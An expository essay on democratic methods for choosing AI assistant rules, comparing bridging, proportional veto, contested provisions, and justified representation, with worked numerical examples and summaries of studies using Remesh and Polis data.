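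In both examples, the minority is almost half the population. Members of a smaller group must each have much more at stake before their losses outweigh everyone else's gains. If the group makes up a share *w* of the population, each member's loss has to be more than (1 − *w*)/*w* times the gain to each person outside it, which is 9 times for a group of 10% and 19 times for a group of 5%. Not everyone would accept weighing losses against gains in this way, since some harms may be wrong to impose however many people gain from them.

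Dahl concluded that constitutional rules can't solve the problem, and he did not accept the equal representation of states in the US Senate as a solution. Equal representation gives people in small states extra influence whether or not they feel strongly. Recorded segments have the same limitation, because they give power based on a shared trait rather than on how much people care.

It is also hard to know how strongly other people feel. Dahl was unsure what such a judgement could be based on, and Douglas Morgan of Northwestern University called this uncertainty "peculiar" in a response to the book. But Kendall and Carey doubted that polls asking people how much they agree measure intensity in a politically useful way.

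Kendall and Carey imagine two couples deciding what to do after dinner. Three of the four people have only mild preferences, but Mr. Smith is exhausted and badly wants to sit and chat. Although some theorists would say he should obviously get his way, Kendall and Carey reject the general principle that a preference should win just because it is intense. They think a political system should help people anticipate how others will react to a decision. Anticipating reactions is easy for four friends but much harder for voters who never meet.

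If strongly held views counted for more, people would have a reason to exaggerate how strongly they feel. Organisers can discourage this by limiting how much emphasis each person can give, for example with a fixed number of voting tokens, as the grant team Inclusive.AI did.

Remesh's pair choices show the order of a person's preferences but not how strong they are. Suppose one person values three responses at 10, 9 and 8, and another values them at 10, 9 and −90. Both will make the same choice between any two of the responses. A large difference between two scores in Remesh's model doesn't measure intensity either, because it means only that the person's choice is easy to predict. Someone may reliably pick one response over another and hardly care which wins.

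The order in which someone ranks responses is still useful because if they would pick almost anything over a particular response, it is probably among those they like least, which a single disagree vote can't show. Konya, Schirch and colleagues describe how Remesh estimates everyone's ranking and then picks a small set of responses so that each participant prefers at least one of them to nearly all others. The moderator, and in a live session the other participants, can therefore see a small group's favourite even when overall agreement with it is low. But the team built the policies from the responses with the highest max-min bridging agreement, so appearing in this set didn't get a response into the policy.

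### The people who opposed every restriction

According to OpenAI's report on the grants, every session run by the Collective Dialogues team included a small group who felt strongly that it was always wrong to restrict AI assistants from answering certain questions. OpenAI wrote that because the group was small, majority voting led to outcomes that its members strongly disagreed with.

This is puzzling because the team ranked responses by their lowest agreement in any segment, and its paper describes no majority vote to select clauses. OpenAI may have meant the final vote, which only measured support, or may have been describing the whole process loosely.

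The ranking gave little protection to people who oppose all restrictions on AI, because they are a group defined by a shared opinion and none of the team's demographic segments identifies them.

OpenAI doesn't give the group's size, but the final votes give a rough upper limit. In the run on wars and conflicts, 94% of voters supported a clause against collecting or revealing information that could put someone at greater risk. A person who rejects every restriction would presumably not support that clause, so at most about 6% of those voters, or 60 out of 1,000, could have held that view.

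Suppose the group makes up 6% of every segment and unanimously rejects a restriction that 85% of everyone else supports. Agreement is then about 80% in every segment. If the group is instead twice as common among men as among women, agreement is about 78% among men and 82% among women. In either case, a reader could not tell from these figures that the whole group had rejected the restriction.

Some opposition to restrictions came from outside this group. In the medical policy, 37% of voters did not support the clause that forbids diagnosis and treatment advice, and a group of 6% would account for less than a sixth of them. The others were unsure or disliked this particular restriction.

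Elicitation inference may have caused fewer problems for this group than for one with a single unusual objection, because these participants probably disagreed with the majority on many responses. Still, Lequeu and colleagues warn that inference can amplify, weaken or erase the patterns of particular groups. They want researchers to check whether it preserves communities of people who vote alike, as well as demographic groups. Checking the 2023 dialogues this way would be especially useful for this group.

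Konya, Schirch and colleagues mention that they could have formed groups by clustering votes instead. That might have made these people visible, although a group of 6% could easily end up inside a larger cluster. If the group did get its own cluster, max-min would give every restriction a score close to zero, including the clause against imitating credible news or statements by world leaders, which 91% of voters supported. The 6% would then determine the result on every question about restrictions.

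It's hard to justify that much power, particularly when a restriction protects people other than the user. Someone who asks for blunt medical information bears much of the risk of using it, while a fake news report mostly harms others. An optional setting for fuller medical answers might satisfy part of the group without changing the default for everyone else. But the 2023 process produced one list of clauses for all users, which didn't easily allow for such a compromise.

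### Bland rules, silence and the status quo

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found no significant association between a statement's ambiguity and its bridging score, the lower of two opinion groups' support rates, in any of four Polis datasets. The correlations were close to zero or negative. These results did not support critics of consensus methods, who often suspect that vague statements do best because each side can interpret them as it likes. The researchers suggest that bridging may depend less on allowing several interpretations than on finding concrete solutions that both groups can endorse.

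This is good evidence against the claim that bridging rewards ambiguity, at least on Polis. But a clear rule can still avoid the real dispute. "Always suggest consulting a medical professional" has only one obvious meaning, and it got 94% support without settling what an AI should say when doctors disagree. After their work with peacebuilders, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues raised the worry that people agree more easily on bland statements, which is partly a worry about this sort of avoidance.

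A process that looks for agreement may also produce nothing on the questions where people most need a decision. For such cases, Konya, Schirch and colleagues suggest choosing the clauses by approval and perhaps keeping bridging for the discussion, where it could correct mistaken beliefs about what others think.

This would produce a decision but remove the small group's protection just when the decision is made. The group would have to hope that the discussion had changed some minds. The "citizens' statement" that final voters read could help, but the facilitators fill it with a diverse selection of the most agreed-upon reasons, so they would have to decide whether to include an argument that convinces only 5% of people.

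Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, propose a similar division of labour for a different reason. They argue that where people have unequal power and deep moral disagreements, language models should not replace the fair and transparent procedures that reconcile competing interests. They would keep the models out of formal democratic decisions and use them to strengthen informal public debate. Their objection concerns language models rather than bridging, but it applies to the Remesh pipeline because GPT-4 wrote the draft clauses.

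Peace negotiations suggest another way to deal with disagreement. Konya, Schirch and colleagues took inspiration from them, and point out that final agreements often go beyond common ground to include trade-offs between the sides. Trade-offs can reflect intensity in a way that separate votes on each clause can't. In this invented example, each member of two groups gains or loses the following amounts:

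| Proposal | Group A | Group B | Max-min agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule X | +5 | −1 | 0% |
| Rule Y | −1 | +5 | 0% |
| Both rules together | +4 | +4 | 100% |

Suppose a small group wants Rule Y, the other participants want Rule X, and everyone would be better off with the pair. A ranking of single rules can still put both at the bottom. The final Remesh vote asked about each policy as a whole, but only after the team had selected the clauses one at a time. Ranking combinations would let groups make such trades, though the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. If the others can adopt Rule X without the small group's consent, however, the group has nothing to trade, and the others have no reason to give it Rule Y.

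When no rule passes, the current situation continues, which favours people who like it. Suppose an AI assistant already refuses to discuss drug doses, and a small group of carers needs that information. If the refusal were only a proposal, the carers could block it by giving it a low score, provided the organisers recorded who they were. Since it is already in place, they have to propose ending it and win approval from every other group.

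Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. Any method that protects minorities, whether or not it uses bridging, has to give up at least one of these properties. Max-min counts groups rather than people, so voters in small groups have more influence. Aligned's 80% floor treats voters alike but makes it easier to reject a guideline than to accept it.

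The 2023 Remesh process was less biased towards the status quo than Aligned because it had no minimum score. The thresholds the team adopted in 2024 reduced the risk of calling something a consensus when it wasn't, but made it more likely that a disputed subject would have no rule.

### A veto that grows with the group

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, propose a more limited veto. It adapts the "proportional veto core" that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. People state which of the candidate rules they approve and also rank them all. Under the *disapproval veto core*, a group can block a rule if none of its members approves it and

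share of the candidates that every member prefers to it > 1 − the group's share of the voters

Suppose 100 people rank ten candidate rules, and 15 of them share the same ranking. Those 15 can block a rule only if they prefer more than 85% of the candidates to it, which means at least nine of the ten. So they can block the rule they rank last, but not the one they rank ninth, because they prefer only eight rules to it. A group of 25 with a shared ranking could block its bottom two.

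An agree vote doesn't record how strongly someone holds a view. Limiting how much a group can block recovers part of that information, because the group has to use its power on the rules it likes least. The method still can't measure whether one group would be harmed more by its last choice than another group would be by its own.

The veto core also doesn't require organisers to define the groups. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) stress this advantage over Polis and Remesh in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, since the guarantee covers every possible set of voters. People who opposed restrictions on AI could have used it even though they had no segment of their own. The Remesh pipeline usually produced 30 to 40 draft clauses. By the formula above, a fully united group of 6% could block two of 40 clauses, or one of 30, which would give it some power but not control over the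 whole policy.

A group's power to block statements depends heavily on how many are in the pool. With only four statements, any group of 10% or less, such as group C, can't block even its last choice. Near-copies can also weaken a veto. If the rule that the group of 15 ranks last appears in three slightly different versions, bringing the pool to 12 statements, the group can still block only one, so two versions survive. Someone could exploit this by submitting several versions of a rule that a minority hates. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that organisers have to choose the source of the statements carefully so that voters broadly accept it.

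On its own, the disapproval veto core can accept a rule that very few people approve, if its opponents don't agree on enough better alternatives. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend an approval-weighted version, in which a group can block a rule if none of its members approves it and

number of people in the group / number of people who approve the rule > 1 − share of the candidates that every member prefers to it

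The table shows how many of ten rules a united group could block if everyone outside it approved them all:

| Group's size out of 100 | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 3 |
| 35 | 3 | 5 |
| 45 | 4 | 8 |

The second version gives large minorities much more power but hardly changes anything for small ones. A rule can't pass if more than half the voters disapprove of it. If fewer outsiders approve of a rule, a group needs fewer members to block it.

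Dong and colleagues tested both versions on several datasets, including 319 cases from OpenAI's CoVal, in which people ranked four AI answers to an ethical prompt and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, a simple majority threshold accepted at least one answer that a group could have blocked under the disapproval veto core. But with only four answers, blocking even the last-ranked one takes more than a quarter of the voters. Majority approval can therefore override a fairly large united minority, but the result does not apply to groups of 5% or 10%.

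Asking everyone to rank dozens of rules isn't practical. Remesh already collects rough data on both approval, through agreement votes, and order, through pair choices, but it would have to predict most of each ranking. Chooi and colleagues describe a method that needs only a sample of people and statements. In one version, a participant repeatedly picks their least favourite statement from a set, which is fairly easy to do.

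This approximation weakens small groups. It includes a tolerance, ε, that is in effect subtracted from each group's share of the voters. With ε = 0.05, a group of 6% has the blocking power of a group of 1%. Reducing ε to 0.01 would give it the power of a group of 5%, but would take roughly 25 times as many questions, because the number of questions grows with 1/ε².

Neither version helps a small group get its own rule adopted, except by giving the group something to trade. The set of accepted rules may also be empty. Hafid and colleagues note that bridging-based selection typically lacks theoretical guarantees. A group that wants its own position on the final list needs a different guarantee, such as justified representation.

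### Marking a provision as contested

The veto core still has to accept or reject each rule. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Living constitutions* that an AI constitution could record some disagreements instead. They are writing about national AI models, and their main example is Denmark.

Each provision of the constitution would have one of three labels. It is *settled* if people agree on the text after deliberation, and *underdetermined* if the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for example because the laws of different countries conflict. It is *contested* if people still disagree in good faith. A contested provision has a primary text and at least one minority text, with a record of who proposed each and why. All these texts are part of the constitution and have equal standing.

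Beltoft and colleagues compare the minority texts to dissenting opinions in constitutional courts, which later majorities sometimes adopt. A record of these texts would also let outsiders notice if the same group kept losing from one revision to the next. Neither a constitution that contains only the winning texts nor a list of clauses sorted by max-min agreement can show this. The researchers want the same body to draft both the winning and minority texts, because a minority text written by someone else might simply be worse.

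Anyone taking part could propose that a provision be contested, but they would have to show that

- the disagreement persists after informed deliberation
- it belongs to a constituency, not just to individuals
- it is about values and not about facts that evidence could settle

These criteria are meant to keep the label rare, so that people don't use it to avoid hard decisions. A religious minority that objects to a rule on principle could probably meet them. The people who opposed restrictions on AI would have more trouble. Their objection is about values and appeared in every session, but Beltoft and colleagues expect contested disagreements to follow social position, and these people may have nothing in common except their opinion. They could therefore fail to get a minority text for much the same reason that the Remesh segments didn't capture them.

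Even when a constitution includes a minority text, the model still has to decide how to respond to a user's question. Beltoft and colleagues leave that choice to those who train and deploy the model, and list several options. The model could present the range of reasonable positions, follow the primary text by default but use the minority text in some deployments, or refer the matter to a human. Their simulations test whether the drafting process withstands participants who act in bad faith, not how well these options work.

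Presenting several positions is useful when someone asks about a moral controversy. It's less useful when the dispute is over whether the assistant should reveal a drug dose, because the assistant takes a side if it includes the dose. In that case, the minority gets what it wants only if somebody offers a version of the assistant that follows the minority's text. Otherwise, the constitution records the minority's objection, but the assistant follows the majority.

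## What tests on real votes show about who is left out

A small group that can't get its rule adopted may still want its position to appear on the list that everyone reads. *Justified representation* is a guarantee of this kind for groups above a certain size. Researchers developed it for committee elections in which voters approve as many candidates as they like, and it works the same way for statements. If an organiser chooses *k* statements for *n* voters, the list satisfies justified representation when every group of at least *n*/*k* voters who all approve the same statement in the pool includes someone who approves a statement on the list.

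With eight statements, the guarantee covers only groups with at least an eighth of the voters, or 12.5%. Organisers don't have to define the groups, because any large enough set of people who agree on one statement counts. The people who opposed every restriction on AI assistants made up at most about 6% of voters, so the guarantee would cover them only on a list of 17 or more statements, which is longer than the list of initial Remesh policies.

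### How the top of a max-min ranking can fail

In this invented example, 100 people belong to two parties of 50. Each party has 30 moderates and 20 committed members, and an organiser wants five statements.

| Statements in the pool | Who approves | Approval in the less favorable party | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five mild statements | The 30 moderates in each party | 60% | 60% |
| Party A's main demand | All 50 members of party A | 0% | 50% |
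| Party B's main demand | All 50 members of party B | 0% | 50% |

Max-min and overall approval both choose the five mild statements, none of which the 40 committed members approve. In each party, 20 of these members share a demand. Each group is a fifth of the voters, so a list of five statements that includes nothing any of them approve fails justified representation. If the two demands replaced two of the mild statements, every voter would approve at least one statement on the list.

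The new list has a lower total max-min score, 1.8 instead of 3.0. Revel and colleagues call the ratio between two such totals, here 1.67, the price of justified representation. They prove that for max-min this ratio can be as high as *k*. But if the voters fall into fewer than *k* groups, and each group has a statement that all its members approve, the ratio is at most *k*/(*k* − γ), where γ is the number of groups. With five statements and two groups, the maximum is 5/3, which is the ratio in this example.

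The guarantee is fairly weak. If one committed member of each party also approved a mild statement, only 19 unrepresented people would share each demand. The original list would then pass, although 38 people would still approve nothing on it.

One or two popular statements can also satisfy the guarantee on their own, leaving the rest of the list unconstrained. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced a balanced version, which matches each voter to one statement and each statement to about *n*/*k* voters. The list fails if *n*/*k* people all rate some statement at or above a certain level and all rate their own matched statements below that level.

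In one example, three voters share a list with three places. Two voters approve statements *a* and *a′*, and the third approves *b* and *b′*. The list *a*, *b*, *b′* satisfies the ordinary guarantee, although it gives two places to the third voter. It fails the balanced version because *a* can represent only one of the two voters who approve it.

### Six questions about protest

Hafid and colleagues compared several selection rules on the public Remesh dialogue about the right to assemble. They divided participants into five segments by self-reported political position. The dialogue had six questions, each with roughly 100 to 300 responses. Most of the votes were Remesh's predictions, and the researchers counted a predicted probability above 0.5 as approval.

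| Rule | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Overall approval | Takes the responses that most people approve |
| Bridging | Takes the responses with the highest max-min agreement across political segments |
| Diversity | Reduces the largest difference in votes between an omitted response and the closest one on the list |
| Justified representation | Adds the response that most unrepresented people approve while at least *n*/*k* of them approve it, then fills the list at random |
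| Balanced version | Does the same, but counts each response as representing only about *n*/*k* people |
| Diverse balanced version | Also tries to avoid responses with similar votes |

The researchers used the rules to choose lists of different lengths and measured how many participants approved nothing on each list. They also chose responses at random to see how much the rules helped. Five random responses left more than 20% of participants unrepresented on the two questions the researchers call controversial, and less than 5% on the other four.

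On the controversial questions, choosing responses by overall approval did about as well as choosing at random, or worse. This can happen because popular responses often appeal to the same people. If the same 60% of participants approve all five chosen responses, 40% approve none, compared with only about 3% if each of the five appeals to a random half of the participants.

Bridging left fewer people unrepresented than overall approval did, especially on short lists. It usually left more people unrepresented than the rules designed for representation. The diverse balanced version generally did best on lists of two or three responses. On longer lists, the diversity rule sometimes beat both justified representation and the ordinary balanced version, although it guarantees neither property. All the rules did better on the four easier questions, where bridging and diversity improved most.

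Bridging scored highest on consensus, which Hafid and colleagues define as the highest max-min agreement of any response on the list. This was guaranteed because bridging chooses responses by that score. The rules for representation have a similar advantage when the measure is how many people are represented. The more informative result is that these rules reached about the same level of consensus as ranking by overall approval, even though they filled their spare places on the list at random.

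For the balanced rules, the paper's definition for yes-or-no votes would, as written, forbid leaving out any response that *n*/*k* people approve. This is much stricter than the definition from Fish and colleagues, and the algorithm doesn't enforce it, so the results describe an approximate method without a proven guarantee. The diverse version treats two responses as similar unless more than 80% of participants voted differently on them. Almost every pair is similar by that standard, so it's hard to attribute the rule's advantage to removing duplicates.

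The predicted votes are a bigger problem. If the model gives someone a 45% chance of approving each of eight responses, a cutoff of 0.5 counts that person as approving none, and therefore as unrepresented. But if the eight chances were independent, the probability of approving none would be 0.55⁸, or less than 1%. The cutoff can therefore exaggerate how many people a list leaves out. The bridging rule also depends on the lowest rate among five political segments, which is noisy on one of the controversial questions because its 105 participants average only 21 per segment.

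Hafid and colleagues repeated most of the comparison with real votes from a virtual citizens' assembly in the UK. About 200 people had discussed nine policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in groups of up to five. Each person wrote an opinion and rated the other opinions in the group on a seven-point scale. The researchers used only the groups of five, which gave them 174 vote matrices, and counted a neutral rating as disapproval.

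The rules for representation again beat overall approval on lists of two or more, so their advantage doesn't depend entirely on Remesh's predictions. For a list of one, overall approval did best because, by definition, the most approved statement leaves the fewest people who approve of nothing on the list. The researchers call this result unexpected.

The public data didn't include political leanings, so the researchers left bridging out of the replication. The replication therefore doesn't test whether bridging represents more people than overall approval does. Choosing from only five opinions per group is also much easier than choosing from 300.

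### Adding representation to bridging

Revel and colleagues tested whether a list can have both high max-min agreement and justified representation. They used ten questions from two Remesh dialogues held in summer 2024, one on campus protests and one on the right to assemble, with about 300 people in each. Hafid and colleagues also used six of these questions, so the two papers are not independent tests.

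They chose eight comments per question and divided participants into left, centre and right. Their algorithm starts like the one for justified representation above, but fills the remaining places with the comments that have the highest max-min agreement. Here are four of the questions, with the share of participants who approved none of the eight comments:

| Question | Overall approval | Bridging | Bridging with justified representation |
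|---|---|---|---|
| How did administrators handle the campus protests? | 31% | 23% | 2% |
| What makes a protest appropriate? | 25% | 28% | 9% |
| How could inappropriate protests be restricted? | 12% | 10% | 2% |
| What should guide administrators? | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| Average of all ten questions | 18% | 15% | 4% |

On average, bridging alone left out about 45 people in a dialogue of 300, and the combined method left out about 12. The combined method also represented more people on the left, in the centre and on the right, although it doesn't use political labels to find unrepresented groups.

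The difference between bridging and overall approval is much less certain. Bridging left out fewer people on six questions, more on three, and the same share on one. Its average advantage is 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 if we treat the ten questions as independent, so it could be chance. Bridging did slightly worse than overall approval on the question about what makes a protest appropriate. Hafid and colleagues class this question as controversial and describe bridging as consistently better than approval. They used five political segments instead of three and looked at many list lengths, which may explain why their finding differs.

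Improving representation lowered the total max-min score only slightly. The bridging list's total was on average 1.06 times that of the combined list, and never more than 1.11 times. The algorithm needed at most two comments to satisfy justified representation, which left at least six of the eight places for the comments with the highest max-min scores. If the top comments have similar scores, the ratio could not have been much above 8/6, or 1.33, even if those two comments had scored zero. By the same reasoning, a ratio of 1.06 means that each added comment scored roughly three quarters as much as the one it replaced, so the additions were not especially divisive.

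The combined list would also match bridging on Hafid and colleagues' measure of consensus, because that measure depends only on the best comment on the list, and the algorithm can always include the comment with the highest max-min agreement. At least with eight places, an organiser can include that comment and still have broad representation.

Much of the improvement comes from how the algorithm searches for unrepresented people, not from the guarantee itself. On the question about how administrators handled the protests, the bridging list already satisfied justified representation, even though it left out 23% of participants, or about 71 people. A group needed 39 members to have a claim, and no comment was approved by 39 of those 71, so the guarantee didn't require any change. The algorithm still found a list that left out only 2%.

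Revel and colleagues also tried Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for qualities such as nuance, respect and reasoning, using only their text. The eight comments it ranked highest left out only about 5% of participants and satisfied justified representation on all ten questions, compared with five for the bridging lists. The researchers suggest that these qualities appeal to a wider range of people than three political groups can capture. But they warn that Remesh's model may predict more approval for longer comments, which Perspective tends to score highly. Without real votes on the same comments, we can't tell which explanation is right.

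The selected comments are another reason for caution. For the question about restricting inappropriate protests, the comments with the highest max-min agreement include one that rejects the question as ridiculous and one that begins by calling it difficult to answer. To represent more people, the algorithm added a comment proposing body searches and metal detectors, and another that reads only "Crowd control; dialogue." Someone who predictably approves of a vague phrase counts as represented, even if it doesn't say what they would have said.

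### Approving one statement out of eight

Both papers count people as represented if they approve anything on the list. A person who mildly likes one statement and hates the other seven counts the same as a person who loves all eight. A clause about citing sources might be enough to count people who opposed restrictions on AI as represented, although it has nothing to do with their objection. Agree votes don't record how strongly people feel, and a different selection rule can't recover that information.

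The measure makes more sense for a discussion than for a set of rules. If one of eight comments expresses your view, other people can read it and respond, and you can ignore the comments you dislike. But if an AI assistant follows eight rules, all eight affect you, including the seven you oppose.

Both papers also define bridging as max-min agreement across political segments. They don't test the Polis product or Aligned's matrix factorization, so the results don't show how many people those methods would leave out. The Remesh data are public, and researchers could fit Aligned's model to them without knowing anyone's politics. But the comments are about protests, and people wrote them to describe their views, not to govern an AI. Both teams point out that their tests used old data, so nobody knows how participants in a live discussion would have reacted to the different lists.

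### A set of views or a set of rules

A representative list of statements may contradict itself. If 60% of people want an assistant to answer questions about vaccines and 40% want it to decline, a list of five can include three statements for answering and two for declining. Such a list summarizes public opinion well, but an assistant can't follow it, because it must either answer or decline. Keeping only the three majority statements would make the instructions consistent but leave the minority unrepresented.

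Chooi and colleagues also distinguish between choosing one statement and choosing several. A set can serve minorities even if its individual statements don't reflect common ground, because different statements can represent different people's views. A single statement has to be tolerable to everyone, so they use a veto rule to choose it. A rulebook contains many statements, but it is closer to a single statement in this respect because all of its rules apply to everyone.

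The Generative Social Choice team, another of the ten that OpenAI funded in 2023, chose to represent different views. Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and condensed the long written answers into five statements. Their method goes through five rounds:

1. GPT-4 writes candidate statements for clusters of participants with similar views.
2. GPT-4 also predicts how well each candidate would express each remaining participant's opinion.
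3. The algorithm keeps the candidate whose 20th-highest predicted rating is best.
4. It matches the 20 participants with the highest ratings to that statement, and continues with the rest.

In the last round, only 20 people remain, and the final statement has to represent all of them. If GPT-4 wrote the best possible statements and predicted every rating perfectly, the five statements would satisfy balanced justified representation among all conceivable statements, not just those that participants wrote. Neither condition holds exactly, so the team tested the result on 100 new people. It asked how well each statement captured their full opinion, a more demanding question than whether they agreed with it. For 75%, a statement captured their full opinion "perfectly", and for another 18%, "mostly".

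Of the remaining seven people, four didn't trust chatbot companies to respect privacy choices or keep data safe, and three thought the benefits of using all available data outweighed the privacy risks. With five statements, the guarantee applies only to groups of at least 20%, so a view held by 7% can be left out even if everything works as intended.

The five statements covered privacy, users' control over personalization, and truthfulness. Each presents a rule as the most important one for chatbot personalization, with a reason and an example. This wording avoids many contradictions, because a chatbot can protect privacy and tell the truth even if people disagree about which matters most. But the statements don't specify what the chatbot should do when those aims conflict, and the algorithm doesn't check whether the statements are compatible.

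A later version of the paper reports a test on a more divisive subject, abortion. In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 people for their views and again produced five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. When 100 new people rated the statements, 84 said that the one matched to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", but no legislature could enact all five.

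The later study also compared the method with giving GPT-4o all the answers and asking for five statements. GPT-4o's list did nearly as well, with an average rating of 5.15 out of 6 against 5.31 for the method's list. To test each list for balanced representation, the researchers then looked for groups whose members all preferred a statement from the other list. The largest such group had five members for the method's list and nine for GPT-4o's, and either list would have failed only with a group of at least 20. The high ratings are therefore better evidence of how well a language model can summarize opinions than of the selection rule's value, although the rule seems to have helped a little.

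In its report on the grants, OpenAI described the team's approach as a way to show the range of opinions "while finding some common ground". It listed the approach under the tension between reaching consensus and representing diversity, but did not say how a company should turn five such positions into one model's behaviour. Fish and colleagues didn't claim to solve that problem either, and their output is a summary for the people who will make the decision.

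A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), makes the method more useful for small groups. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia let the organiser set a total length instead of a number of statements, and the support a statement needs is proportional to its length. If 200 people share 100 words, a 25-word statement has to represent 50 people, but a five-word statement has to represent only ten. A group of 5% could therefore get a statement included by keeping it to five words. This is a sensible way to divide a reader's attention, but it would work poorly for sharing power over a rulebook, because a five-word rule can bind everyone as firmly as a long one.
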